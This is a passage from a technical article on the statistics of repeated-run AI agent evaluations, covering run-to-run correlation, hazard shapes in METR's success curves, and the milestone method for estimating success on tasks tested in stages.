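*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) recommends reporting this kind of measure, the intraclass correlation, alongside accuracy. It compares two evaluations that both have 73% accuracy but correlations of 0.66 and 0.30. With pass-or-fail scoring, two runs would both succeed on 66% of tasks in the first evaluation and 59% in the second. The paper treats a value below 0.5 as poor reliability, but notes that the value may be low because the tasks differ too little in difficulty. For instance, an agent with a 99% chance of passing every task would have a correlation of zero.

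Squaring an observed success rate overestimates the square of the true rate, p², on average, because chance variation in the observed rate raises the average of its square. If an agent succeeds in y of n runs, the standard unbiased estimate of p² is y(y − 1) / (n(n − 1)), the share of pairs of runs in which both succeeded. For six successes in eight runs, this formula gives 54%, while squaring 6/8 gives 56%. For one success in two runs, the estimates are 0% and 25%.

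### Runs can agree even when subtasks are independent

Correlation between runs differs from correlation between subtasks within a run. The table lists four causes of failure in a task of 50 subtasks.

| Cause of failure | One run succeeds | Two runs both succeed | Subtasks correlated | Runs correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fresh 2% risk at every subtask | 36% | 13% | No | No |
| The agent can never do 2% of the pool, and tasks draw from it independently | 36% | 36% | No | Yes |
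| Each subtask fails in 2% of runs, half of the time because of an outage that spoils the whole run | 60% | 36% | Yes | No |
| A 1% risk per subtask in half of the tasks and 9% in the other half | 31% | 18% | Yes | Yes |

Repeated runs therefore cannot show whether subtasks are independent. In Sourbut's pure pool, the subtasks are independent, yet every rerun ends the same way. An outage makes many subtasks fail together but doesn't affect a rerun the next day. To measure correlation between subtasks, an evaluator needs a record of each step, like the one Lin and colleagues made in the simulated household.

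Correlation between runs determines how useful a retry is. It also helps explain why success falls as tasks get longer, which is what Zhao uses it for.

### Why one success curve fits several explanations

Hamilton and Ord took the falling hazard in METR's success curves as a sign that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. In a preprint dated November 2026, Zhao shows that the curves cannot support this conclusion. In his model, the agent completes a task of human time t with probability

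p = exp(−Z × (t/s)^k)

Here Z is the difficulty of the individual task, which statisticians call its frailty, and s sets the time scale. The within-task shape k has the same role for a single task as κ has for a success curve, so the hazard rises if k is above 1 and falls if it is below 1. Tasks can differ in difficulty in any way, as long as the spread is the same at every task length.

The observed success curve is the average of p over all tasks of a given length. As in the earlier mixture of easy and hard tasks, differences in difficulty can make a hazard appear to fall but not to rise. Zhao proves that a log-logistic curve with slope β can result from any k ≥ β, but no smaller k. For a Weibull curve with shape κ, k can be any value ≥ κ.

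A κ of 0.6 is thus compatible with a falling, constant or rising hazard within each task, however precisely METR measures the curve. Zhao simulated tasks that each had a constant hazard but differed in difficulty. A Weibull fit to the results gave κ = 0.53, lower than the values around 0.6 that changed Ord's mind.

An evaluator can apply the result to METR's curves by dividing the 80% horizon by the 50% horizon. If the ratio is below a quarter, β is below 1 and all three kinds of hazard remain possible. If it is above a quarter, β is above 1 and, in this model, the hazard must rise within tasks. Most of the AI models in METR's newer release have a β below 1.

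### How a second run identifies the within-task shape

The chance that two runs of the same task both succeed is

p² = exp(−2Z × (t/s)^k) = exp(−Z × (2^(1/k) × t/s)^k)

The chance that two runs both succeed at a task equals the chance that one run succeeds at an equally difficult task 2^(1/k) times as long. The same relation holds for the averages over all tasks, so the pass^2 curve is the single-run curve shifted left by 1/k on an axis where each unit is a doubling of human time.

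If the hazard is constant, two separate one-hour runs expose the agent to as much risk as a single two-hour run, so the curves are one doubling apart. If the hazard rises during a task, the second hour of a long run is riskier than the first, so two one-hour runs carry as much risk as a single run of less than two hours. If the hazard falls, they carry as much risk as a single run of more than two hours.

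The next table shows this for a log-logistic curve with β = 0.8. All four rows have the same single-run curve, and the last two columns are for tasks at the 50% horizon.

| Hazard within a task | k | Two runs are equivalent to one run of a task | Both runs succeed | The two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling | 0.8 | 2.4 times as long | 33% | 33% |
| Constant | 1 | 2 times as long | 36% | 27% |
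| Rising | 2 | 1.4 times as long | 43% | 14% |
| Always or never solved | no upper limit | no longer | 50% | 0% |

Zhao also proves a more general result that doesn't require the hazard inside a task to follow the Weibull formula. If the average hazard up to each point never increases with length, the two curves are at least one doubling apart at every success rate. A gap of less than one doubling is evidence against a constant or steadily falling hazard.

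### What METR's repeated runs show

METR has published individual run results in two releases. After removing duplicates, Zhao had 41,629 runs on 170 tasks in the older release and 24,008 runs on 228 tasks in the newer one. The releases share 155 tasks, so they are not independent tests. For each model, he fitted a log-logistic curve to the single-run success rates, then shifted it horizontally to match the pass^2 rates. He obtained 95% intervals by repeatedly resampling families of similar tasks.

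Runs launched together can have the same outcome for reasons unrelated to the task, such as a shared server fault. Such faults would make the two curves look too close and bias the result towards a rising hazard. Zhao therefore repeated the analysis using only pairs of runs from different batches, with batches separated by gaps of at least an hour between start times.

No model's interval for 1/k was entirely above one in any of the formal analyses, so none of them clearly showed a falling hazard. Zhao stresses that this does not rule out a falling hazard. The evidence for a rising hazard is mixed. The table shows how many frontier models (those with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes) had an interval entirely below one.

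| Runs compared | Older release | Newer release |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| All pairs, only tasks timed on people | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |

In the older release, the cross-batch estimates of 1/k ranged from 0.24 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to 0.43 for Claude Opus 4.5. Requiring two successes instead of one therefore lowered the success rate about as much as making the task 18% to 35% longer. With a constant hazard, it would lower the rate as much as doubling the task's length. Zhao cites an analysis by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría with a similar result for four runs. On average across models, the task length at which all four runs succeed half the time was about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the single-run horizon, while a constant hazard would make it four times shorter.

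The last row is the main reason for caution. In the newer suite, 29% of the human times are expert estimates, according to Nguyen and Fithian. When Zhao left out the tasks with estimated times, the intervals widened because there was less data, but the typical estimate also moved. Across all eligible models in the newer release, the median 1/k was 0.66 with all tasks, 0.78 with only timed tasks and 0.98 with only estimated ones. Both subsets were closer to a constant hazard than the full set, so part of the apparent rise in hazard may come from combining two kinds of task. It may also come from errors in the recorded times. Zhao could not determine which was responsible, and the comparison is rough because fewer models had enough estimated tasks.

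### The assumptions behind the estimate

Some of the assumptions, if wrong, would bias the estimate in a known direction.

| If this happens | Effect on the estimated 1/k |
|---|---|
| Runs agree because of a shared fault, not because of the task | Too low, which favours a rising hazard |
| Evaluators rerun some tasks more often because of their difficulty | Either direction, though too high in both of Zhao's examples |
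| Long tasks come from different sources than short ones | Either direction |
| Recorded human times contain random measurement error | Too high, which favours a falling hazard |

Comparing batches protects against a fault that lasts an hour but not one that lasts for weeks. Zhao also looked for extra agreement between runs in the same batch. For the frontier models in the older release, the estimated extra correlation was 0.17 (interval −0.43 to 0.82). That interval includes correlations of 0.57 to 0.77, which would be enough to remove the apparent rise, so the test cannot rule out that explanation.

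The estimate also depends on the single-run curve being log-logistic. The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes does not fit that shape. When Zhao allowed any declining curve, every interval included 1 and the analysis provided little information. He also did not correct for testing many models.

Zhao, the preprint's only author, states that AI assistants did much of the mathematical derivation, wrote and checked the code, and drafted the text, and that he personally checked the proofs and results. Readers can verify the relation between the two curves with one line of algebra, but the estimates depend on a longer series of choices about data and software, so they need independent replication before forecasters rely on them.

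### A rising hazard or tasks that get harder

Even if the estimates are right, a k above 1 doesn't necessarily mean that an agent gets worse as it works. That conclusion depends on the prefix assumption, that a short task behaves like the start of a longer one, and this can't be tested with METR's data. Zhao offers another explanation, that difficulty grows faster than the time humans need for a task. An eight-hour task may require expertise that no one-hour task does, so the agent may be more likely to fail from the first minute.

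Sourbut's pool of subtasks suggests a related explanation. Suppose the agent can never do 1% of the subtasks in the pool and has a fresh 1% risk of failing each of the others. One run then completes n subtasks with probability 0.99^(2n). Two runs of the same task face the same impossible subtasks but separate fresh risks, so both succeed with probability 0.99^(3n), the same as one run's chance on a task 1.5 times as long. The one-run and two-run success curves are therefore 0.58 doublings of task length apart, and Zhao's method would give k = 1.7. Yet averaged over tasks, the chance of failing the next subtask stays at about 2% throughout.

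Zhao's model excludes this case because it assumes that the spread of difficulty is the same at every length, whereas longer tasks in the pool are more likely to contain an impossible subtask. A third run would hardly help to tell the pool from Zhao's model, because the two give similar results. Success on all three runs of a task would be as likely as success on a single run of a task twice as long in the case of the pool, or 1.9 times as long in the case of Zhao's model.

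If the pool were the right explanation, his cross-batch estimates for the older release would imply that about two-thirds to four-fifths of failures came from subtasks the agent could never do. That range is illustrative, because METR's success curves are not the exponentials that this pool would produce. But it shows that fixed obstacles can make runs agree strongly even if the agent's performance doesn't decline during a run.

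### Tasks of the same length differ in difficulty

A simpler count from the same data supports the idea that agents tend to fail the same tasks. Nguyen and Fithian grouped the runs by model and task and found that in 83% of the groups, the runs either all succeeded or all failed. If runs were independent and every task of a given length had the success rate on the fitted curve, this would be true of only about 60% of the groups.

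The expected figure is high because METR's suite includes many tasks that are very easy or very hard for a given model. A task with a 99% success rate has the same result in all eight runs 92% of the time, but one with a 50% rate does so less than 1% of the time. The excess over 60% shows that success rates for tasks of the same length are more extreme than the curve suggests, but it does not show why, since a fault shared by all the runs of a task would also increase agreement.

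Nguyen and Fithian account for the agreement by giving each task a difficulty that applies to all models and allowing a further correlation between runs by the same model, since each model may have its own strengths and weaknesses. As a result, eight runs of one task count for less in the fit than single runs of eight different tasks. In METR's note on modelling assumptions, Barry tried a similar adjustment with a fixed correlation of 0.1 between runs, which means eight runs of one task provide as much information about the average success rate as single runs of 4.7 different tasks.

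The true correlation may be much higher near an agent's 50% horizon. For GPT-5 in the older release, Zhao's fitted curves imply that two runs both succeed on about 45% of tasks at the horizon, close to the maximum of 50%. The chance that a rerun succeeds would be about 90% after one success and about 10% after one failure. A single trial run would then predict the result of a rerun much better than the task's length does.

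Moss estimated how much difficulty varies by comparing how different AI models performed on the same tasks. In his fit, a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length was as hard as an average task 4.7 times as long. Because of this variation, his 80% horizon for a task of average difficulty (the typical horizon) differs from his 80% horizon for a task chosen at random (the marginal horizon). The two horizons are equal at 50% success. At 80%, the marginal horizon is shorter because unusually hard tasks lower the average success rate more than unusually easy ones can raise it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss estimated a typical horizon of 21 minutes and a marginal horizon of 0.8 minutes, compared with METR's 15 minutes.

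Researchers at METR replied that their curve is closer to the marginal definition because it pools all the tasks of each length. Moss accepted that METR's method does not give the typical horizon. A statistician working with METR had built a similar model and found marginal 80% horizons for recent models about twice as long as METR's, rather than many times shorter. He suspected that Moss's model treated errors in the estimated human times as real differences in difficulty. Only about five of the 30 longest tasks had been timed on people. The distinction between the two horizons is sound, but the size of the gap is still disputed.

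### Repeated runs on coding tasks

Running each task ten times shows the mix of fixed and chance failures more clearly. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three open-weight models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent fixes a reported problem in a software project and automated tests check the result. They paired each model with two scaffolds, the programs that let it search files and run commands, and collected 60,000 runs in all.

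The table shows their results for two of these agents, next to the rates expected if every task had the same chance of success.

| | DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym | Devstral-2 with nano-agent |
|---|---|---|
| Single run succeeds | 34.4% | 63.5% |
| At least one of five runs succeeds | 52.9% | 76.2% |
| The same, if all tasks were equally hard | 88% | 99% |
| All five runs succeed | 15.5% | 49.1% |
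| The same, if all tasks were equally hard | 0.5% | 10% |

If each agent always passed the same tasks, its single-run success rate would equal both the share of tasks it passes at least once in five runs and the share it passes all five times. The results lie well between the two extremes. In five runs, DeepSWE-preview would get mixed results on about 37% of the tasks and Devstral-2 on about 27%. DeepSWE-preview would fail most of its remaining tasks in every run, while Devstral-2 would pass most of its remaining tasks in every run.

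Runs of the same task can differ by chance from the first few tokens. DeepSWE-preview's runs with nano-agent typically diverged at the fifth token at its usual temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each token. At a temperature of zero, the model should always choose the most probable token, but the runs still diverged at around the 56th because small differences in numerical processing can change the choice. In one example at zero temperature, two runs of Qwen3-32B were identical for 93 tokens. One then searched a single file and put the fix in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and succeeded.

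Bjarnason and colleagues expect such differences to grow on longer tasks, but they did not compare tasks of different lengths. All three models are weaker than current frontier models, so the results do not show how often the latest agents fail by chance.

Newer benchmarks suggest that consistency depends heavily on the agent and the type of task. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that 19.3% of single runs passed and 13.8% of five-run sequences passed every time. If all tasks were equally hard, almost no sequences would pass all five runs. The share of tasks whose scores varied between runs ranged from 18% for one model to 46% for another. An earlier set of runs gave 25% for the second model with the same configuration, so an agent's consistency is difficult to measure.

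*DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis, reports that on one class of tasks 11 of 13 agents never got all three attempts right, and concludes that these failures recur. This result, a pass^3 of zero, is weak evidence on its own, because an agent with an independent 20% chance of success on each attempt would also pass all three less than 1% of the time. Failures recur on the same tasks only if the chance of at least one success in three attempts is also low. On another class of tasks, GPT-6 Astra's rates for at least one success and for three successes were equal, so its three attempts at each task always agreed.

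### A procedure for evaluators

Two runs per task are the minimum, and five are a reasonable default. A task with a 50% success rate gives matching results half the time with two runs, but only 6% of the time with five. Half of the runs should start on a different day, with the same model version and settings, so that the evaluator can compare pairs from different batches. The evaluator should decide how to treat crashes and outages before seeing any results. Tasks that every model passes or fails should be kept, because dropping them raised the estimate of 1/k by 0.15 to 0.32 in Zhao's simulations.

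More runs cannot replace more tasks. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, give the variance of a measured success rate as

(variance of p between tasks + average of p(1 − p) / N) / M

for M independently chosen tasks with N runs each. Suppose the average success rate is 50% and the correlation between runs is 0.77. Fifty tasks then give a standard error of 7.1 percentage points with one run each and 6.3 with eight. Using 100 tasks with four runs each, the same 400 runs give 4.5 points. Tasks from one family resemble each other, so ten variants of one problem count as fewer than ten tasks.

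Tasks close to the agent's 50% horizon are the most useful for determining the shape of the hazard, because the explanations' predictions differ most there. In the example with β = 0.8, two runs have different outcomes on 27% of these tasks if the hazard is constant and on 14% if k is 2. With two runs per task, the evaluator needs about 50 tasks for that difference to be twice its standard error. The evaluator also needs tasks of other lengths to draw the curve.

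The first plot to make is a histogram of success rates for tasks of similar length, next to the histogram that chance would produce if every task had the same rate. Peaks at 0 and 100% mean that the tasks differ. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks into those an agent solves consistently, inconsistently or never. These categories are convenient, but where a task falls depends partly on the number of runs. For example, in five runs, an agent with a 90% success rate on a task will succeed every time with 59% probability, and one with a 20% rate will fail every time with 33% probability.

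The second plot shows the single-run and pass^2 curves against human time, which doubles with each step on the horizontal axis. The evaluator then measures the horizontal distance between the two curves at several success rates.

| Pattern | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| At each length, pass^2 is close to the square of the single-run rate | Tasks of the same length are about equally hard and failures are mostly chance, so a retry often helps |
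| pass^2 is close to the single-run rate | The agent fails the same tasks each time, so a retry rarely helps |
| Tasks differ, and the curves are about one doubling apart | A constant hazard within each task is a reasonable description |
| The curves are clearly less than one doubling apart | The hazard rises within tasks, difficulty grows faster than human time, some obstacles are fixed, or runs share a fault |
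| The curves are clearly more than one doubling apart | The hazard falls within tasks, or errors in human times or selective reruns have distorted the estimate |

To separate the explanations for a distance below one doubling, the evaluator has to examine what happens during each run. Zhao recommends repeated runs on shortened versions of the same task, each ending at a different point. A first check that takes less work is to record the stage at which each run fails. If an agent fails all five runs of a four-stage task at the third stage, that stage probably requires something the agent cannot do. If the five failures are spread over all four stages, chance errors are a more likely cause, and another attempt is more likely to succeed.

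## Estimating a whole task from parts tested separately

If an agent almost never completes a task, runs from the start reveal little about the late stages, because hardly any reach them. The milestone method avoids this problem by starting some runs partway through.

The evaluator first divides the task into stages that the agent must pass in a fixed order, and decides how to check whether it has passed each one. The evaluator then prepares the state in which each stage begins, meaning the files, accounts and message history that a run would have after passing everything before. A person can write this state by hand, or the evaluator can save it from one of the agent's own successful runs. The agent makes several runs from the start of each stage, and the evaluator multiplies the success rates:

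P(task succeeds) ≈ (s₁/n₁) × (s₂/n₂) × … × (sₘ/nₘ)

Here m is the number of stages, and the agent succeeded in sᵢ of its nᵢ runs at stage i. The formula is the chain rule, with a separate experiment to measure each conditional probability.

The last step is to put an interval around the estimate, which matters most when the agent never passes some stage and the product is zero. One approach treats every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely before the test, then updates on the results. After s successes in n runs, the mean of the updated distribution for a stage is (s + 1)/(n + 2). For the whole task, a program can draw one rate from each stage's updated distribution, multiply the rates, repeat this thousands of times and use the range of the products as the interval.

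### The 2024 evaluation that introduced the method

Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced the method in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). *Analyzing DeepMind's Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, a forum post by researchers who later tested the method, describes it as the first of several fallbacks. The DeepMind team began with complete runs and tested the stages separately only if none succeeded. If the agent also failed to make progress at a stage, a human expert helped by choosing among its proposed actions.

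On one task with four stages, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each failed all ten runs at every stage. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) reports that the DeepMind team's upper bound on the chance of completing the task in one attempt, the upper end of a one-sided 97.5% interval, was below 1 in 2,700.

The method can get such a small number from forty failures only because it multiplies the stages' success rates. When a stage fails in all ten runs, its average plausible success rate is 1/12, and the product of four such averages is 1 in 20,736. Ten failures at a single stage, taken alone, leave success rates of up to 28% plausible.

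The result also depends on how the evaluator divides the task, even if the agent fails every run. The same forty failures spread over eight stages, with five runs at each, would give an average success rate of 1 in 5.8 million. Part of the difference exists before the first run, because treating all success rates as equally likely at each stage implies an average of 1 in 16 for a task with four stages and 1 in 256 for a task with eight. Unlike this interval, an estimate based on a constant hazard stays the same however finely the task is divided.

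### What testing the stages separately saves

Suppose an agent passes each of two stages one time in 20, and so completes the task one time in 400. Of 100 complete runs, about 95 will fail at the first stage, and there is a 78% chance that none will succeed. If the evaluator instead runs each stage 100 times, they can expect about five successes at each. In the forum post's ten million simulations of the two designs, the variance of the milestone estimate was 9.5 times lower than that of the estimate from complete runs.

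That comparison favors the milestone method because it counts the resources for a full run even when the run fails at the first stage. If the evaluator stops failed runs early and every stage uses the same resources, 190 attempts at the whole task use about as much as 200 stage runs, and the milestone method's advantage falls to a factor of about five. Dividing the task further helps less and less. In the post's simulations, eight stages did nearly as well as sixteen.

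### When the same runs succeed throughout

Suppose an agent passes each of four stages in 50% of the runs that start there. Multiplying the four rates gives 0.5⁴, or about 6%. But if the same runs succeed at every stage, the agent completes the task 50% of the time, which is the upper Fréchet limit.

This could happen if the instructions are ambiguous and the agent reads them correctly in half of its runs. It keeps the same reading to the end and succeeds only if that reading is correct. A fresh run that starts at the third stage has to interpret the instructions again, so it fails half the time, but an agent that reached the third stage on its own has already read them correctly.

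The next table gives a less extreme case, in which the agent passes each stage 80% of the time with the correct reading and 20% of the time with the wrong one.

| Stage | Success in fresh runs from a prepared state | Success in runs that passed every earlier stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 68% |
| 3 | 50% | 76% |
| 4 | 50% | 79% |
| Whole task | 6% | 21% |

The agent is usually doing well in runs that reach a late stage. Here, it has interpreted the instructions correctly in 98% of the runs that reach the fourth stage. A state written by hand contains the work of the earlier stages but not the agent's interpretation of the instructions, so the evaluator measures the rates in the middle column, and multiplying them gives the wrong estimate for the whole task. Restarting from the agent's own saved runs, with their message history, brings the measured rates close to those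 in the right-hand column. It doesn't reproduce conditions outside the saved state, such as a slow server on the day of the original run.

When some tasks are harder than others, an evaluator should also multiply the stage success rates within each task before averaging over tasks. Averaging the stage rates first makes the estimate too low, as averaging step rates does.

### Prepared states and unplanned routes

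Starting a stage from files that a person prepared can make the estimate too high, because the files may lack small errors that the agent would have made and that would have caused trouble later. It can also make the estimate too low, if the files are organised in a way that is unfamiliar to the agent. If the evaluator also gives each stage a fresh budget and a short message history, late stages will be easier than in a complete run.

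Both directions appeared in one task from the forum post, in which the agent had to modify a program, run it and modify it again. Only seven of 100 runs passed the first stage, all with poor-quality solutions. Starting the second stage from these solutions gave an estimate of 0.1% for the whole task, while starting from a human-written solution gave 4.3%. The measured rate was 1%, but that was one success in 100 complete runs, which is compatible with true rates from 0.03% to 5.4%. The estimate therefore depended heavily on the starting solution, but there were too few complete runs to tell which choice was better. The 100 second-stage runs that started from the agent's solutions also had only seven different starting states, so they contained less information than 100 independent runs, and an interval that treats them as independent is too narrow.

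Routes that the evaluator did not plan for make the estimate too low. The post gives several examples:

- In one of the DeepMind tasks, the agent could have installed a piece of software before signing up for a service, although the stages required the opposite order.
- An agent that failed a stage with 12 possible answers could still guess the right one and continue.
- An agent solved a running problem in marathons per hour, while the stages expected kilometres per hour.
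- Some agents guessed the output of a long program without running it, or forgot to submit an intermediate answer.

A shortcut raises a task's success rate by a larger factor when success along the planned route is rarer. Suppose the AI finds a way to skip two of four stages in one run out of five. If each stage has a 50% success rate, the shortcut raises the task's success rate from 6% to 10%. If each stage has a 10% success rate, it raises the task's rate from 0.01% to 0.21%, about 21 times as high. Overlooking a shortcut therefore distorts the estimate most, in proportion, when successes are rare, which is also when the milestone method is most useful.

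### How far the estimates were from measured success

Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) also measured the error directly in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*. They used ten tasks with two to eight stages each, such as writing a script and using its output in two further scripts. They deliberately chose tasks in which each stage depends on the one before, which favours the method. GPT-4o attempted six of the tasks and GPT-3.5 the other four.

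For every task, the agent made 100 complete runs and 100 runs at each stage. Runs at later stages continued from a randomly chosen successful run of the previous stage, with that run's message history and remaining message allowance. The researchers graded the complete runs under a strict rule, which required the correct answer at every stage, in order, and again using only the final answer.

| Task | Stages | Milestone estimate | Complete runs, strict rule | Complete runs, final answer only |
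|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling a number repeatedly | 8 | 95% | 96% | 96% |
| Calculating with a Fibonacci number | 3 | 25% | 27% | 29% |
| Analysing food sales | 2 | 77% | 73% | 95% |
| Calculating volumes of freon | 2 | 56% | 58% | 91% |
| Solving puzzles in a series of folders | 5 | 39% | 46% | 79% |
| Average of all ten tasks | | 44% | 46% | 58% |

On average, the milestone estimate was 14 percentage points below the rate at which agents got the final answer right, an underestimate of about a quarter. For seven of the ten tasks, the measured rate was above the estimate's 97.5% upper limit. For two of those seven, it exceeded the limit by less than two points, which is within the error of a rate measured in 100 runs.

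Nearly all of the gap comes from the grading rule. Under the strict rule, the average difference is two points, about what chance would produce. Multiplying therefore worked well when the agent had to follow the planned route and each stage began from the agent's own earlier work. The experiment is evidence of a bias from unplanned routes and missing intermediate answers, but it provides little evidence of how wrong the product would be with handwritten states, which the DeepMind team used.

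Højmark and colleagues expect the bias to grow on complex tasks. For instance, an agent debugging a large codebase could reasonably start with any of several bugs, so any fixed order excludes valid solutions. They did not test such tasks, and the models they used date from 2024.

The expert fallback did much worse. The expert looks through the agent's proposed actions, from most to least probable, and takes the first that would make progress. Each choice multiplies the estimate by 1/(i(i + 1)), where i is the position of the chosen action. Even if the agent's first proposal is always good, every step halves the estimate, so eight steps give 1 in 256, or 0.4%. The doubling task received this estimate, although the agent completed it 96% of the time.

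A few complete runs can reveal a large error in a milestone estimate. Five complete runs have only a 3% chance of all failing if the true success rate is 50%, but a 72% chance if it is 6%. The check is useless for a success rate of 1 in 2,700, because every run will probably fail even if the evaluator does as many as is practical. The evaluator can still test the same division into stages on an easier version of the task or with a stronger agent.

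### How many failures a claim about repeated attempts needs

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues consider how to bound an agent's chance of completing a task within B attempts, given a record with no successes, which they call a clean sheet. An attempt is one try at one stage. Evaluators may need this bound because an agent in use may try many times.

An agent's chance of completing a whole task depends on how much progress it loses when it fails. Consider an agent that must pass four stages, has a 1% chance of passing a stage on each attempt, and can make 20 attempts in total. If every failure sends it back to the start, its chance of completing the task is about 1 in 6 million. If it keeps every stage it has passed, it needs only four successes in any of the 20 attempts, and its chance is about 1 in 23,000.

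The paper proves a bound for both cases by counting the places where the successes could fall. With p₁ to pₘ as the success rates measured at the stages,

P(task completed within B attempts) ≤ C × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ

If failures erase all progress, the agent needs m successes in a row, and there are C = B − m + 1 places where that run could start. If the agent keeps its progress, C is the number of ways to choose m attempts out of B.

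From this bound, the researchers calculate how many failed test runs support a claim that the chance is at most ε, with a probability α of certifying an agent that is actually above ε. When the risk is small and B is large, the number is approximately

ln(1/α) × (B/ε)^(1/m)

if failures erase all progress, and

ln(1/α) × B / (m! × ε)^(1/m)

if they erase none. The researchers also prove that no valid procedure can do substantially better in this limit. For four stages, a million attempts, a risk of at most 1 in 10,000 and 97.5% confidence, the first case takes about 1,200 failures and the second about 16 million.

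Tasks with checkpoints lie in between, and for these the theorems also show how to divide test runs among the stages. Suppose one part of a task has three stages, another has a single stage, and the agent passes each stage 1% of the time. A failure erases progress only within the current part. The single stage takes about 100 attempts and the three-stage part about a million, so an agent with 10,000 attempts will almost certainly pass the single stage. In the limit of small risks, the best plan divides the test runs equally among the three stages and assigns almost none to the single stage. These optimality results apply only when every test run fails.

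### The 2024 record reanalysed

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues then applied their method to the DeepMind record of four stages with ten failures at each. They asked how many attempts the agent could make before the record no longer supported a risk of at most 1%, at 97.5% confidence. The table shows the answer for this and other numbers of runs.

| Failed runs at each stage | Attempts covered if failures erase all progress | Attempts covered if the agent keeps its progress |
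|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 6 |
| 10 (the 2024 record) | 169 | 10 |
| 20 | 2,427 | 19 |
| 40 | 37,061 | 37 |

A longer, computer-assisted proof raises the figure from 169 to 185. An agent working on a computer usually keeps the files it makes, so much ordinary work is closer to the last column, where four times as many test runs cover less than four times as many attempts.

The reanalysis does not show that the DeepMind team's bound was wrong, and the team made no claim about repeated attempts. The numbers in the reanalysis also depend on two assumptions that cannot be tested from the record. The first is that the agent has no alternative route. The second is that, whatever has happened earlier, the agent's chance of passing the next stage is no higher than the chance measured from the prepared state. The results of Højmark and colleagues are a reason to doubt both. The reanalysis is a preprint,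 and the material needed to reproduce its calculations is available only on request, though readers can check the counting argument themselves.

The condition about histories accounts for correlation between stages. A limit on the average success rate is not enough, as the paper shows with a two-stage task in which one hidden factor decides every attempt, like the single coin that decided both steps in Lin and colleagues' example. If that factor is favourable in 10% of cases, each stage succeeds 10% of the time and the product of the two rates is 1%, but the agent completes the task 10% of the time.

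Without the assumption about dependence, the saving from testing stages separately can disappear. To support a claim that one pass through four stages succeeds at most once in 10,000 tries, the paper's method needs 36 failed stage runs, while testing only complete runs requires about 36,900 failures. Almost all of that difference comes from the assumption, since the paper notes that the gain from multiplying requires it.

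The 2024 record shows how much the estimate depends on whether the stages are independent. If one hidden condition decided every stage and varied independently between test runs, forty failures would rule out only success rates above 8.8%, because 0.912^40 is 2.5%. The agent might complete the whole task as often as once in 11 tries. This is an extreme case, and the 8.8% and the published 1 in 2,700 come from different kinds of interval. But the forty failures are compatible with both figures, so choosing between them depends on what the evaluator believes about the dependence between stages.

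### Conditional probabilities in recent risk models

Analysts who estimate the risk of a harmful chain of events have the same problem, usually with less data. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) lists dependence between steps among the main obstacles to quantifying AI risk. Several models from 2025 at least partly replace the method of simply multiplying the steps' probabilities.

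The simplest change is to ask for conditional probabilities from the start. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) gives an example with three factors: the chance that a capability exists, the chance that someone misuses it given that it exists, and the chance of harm given the misuse. Its workbook also has assessors consider whether one step makes later steps more or less likely. Conditional probabilities are the right quantities for the chain rule, but an assessor asked for one may still give a marginal probability.

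*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) requires success at every step, but experts give one joint probability for repeated steps of the same kind because a method that has worked once may work again. Suppose the first use succeeds 50% of the time and each later use succeeds 90% of the time if all earlier uses succeeded. All three uses then succeed about 40% of the time, compared with 12.5% if they are treated as independent at 50% each. The model also conditions its estimates on benchmark scores, so the estimates for several steps can rise together for a more capable AI system, which captures some of the dependence between them.

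The same model allows for alternative methods within a step. A step may need every method to work, let the actor try all of them, or let the actor try only one. If two methods each work 30% of the time and fail independently, the step's chance of success is 9% in the first case, 51% in the second and 30% in the third. This partly addresses the problem that Højmark and colleagues found, but only for alternatives the analyst has thought of.

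*Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) explicitly models the dependence between stages of a workflow. It estimates how each stage behaves by itself, then links the stages with a Markov chain, in which the next stage depends on the current state, or with a copula, a function that combines separate distributions into a joint one. The analyst still has to choose the form of the link, and testing stages separately provides no data for that choice.

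*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), the companion to the cybersecurity model, describes quantitative risk modelling for AI as "still in its infancy". It divides scenarios into measurable steps, so an analyst could compare some of the experts' conditional probabilities with test results. Using a harmless stand-in task, the analyst would record how often agents pass a step after reaching it themselves and how often they pass it when started from a prepared state.

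## Judging the approximation in software and in other domains

Sourbut claimed that within a domain such as software engineering, an analyst can treat a task as a more or less random combination of subtasks and get a good enough answer. If he is right, a single failure rate for each agent should predict that agent's success on tasks of different lengths, and the remaining prediction errors should look random from task to task.

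Evaluators can check the first prediction by comparing tasks of one length with tasks twice as long. Under a constant hazard, an agent that completes a share S of the shorter tasks completes S² of the longer ones, so its odds of failure grow by a factor of

1 + 1/S

If subtasks are independent and share the same failure rate, doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by 3 when the agent succeeds on the shorter task 50% of the time, and by at least 2 at any success rate. If the odds grow by less than this model predicts, no single failure rate fits the agent's results at both lengths.

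For the second prediction, the evaluator subtracts the predicted success rate on each task from the actual one and looks for patterns in the differences. If several models do worse than predicted on the same task, it may contain a subtask that none of them can do, which can happen even if subtasks enter tasks at random. But if the same models also do worse than predicted on certain other tasks, those tasks probably require the same skills, since two tasks drawn at random from a large pool would have little in common.

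### Software tasks of the same length

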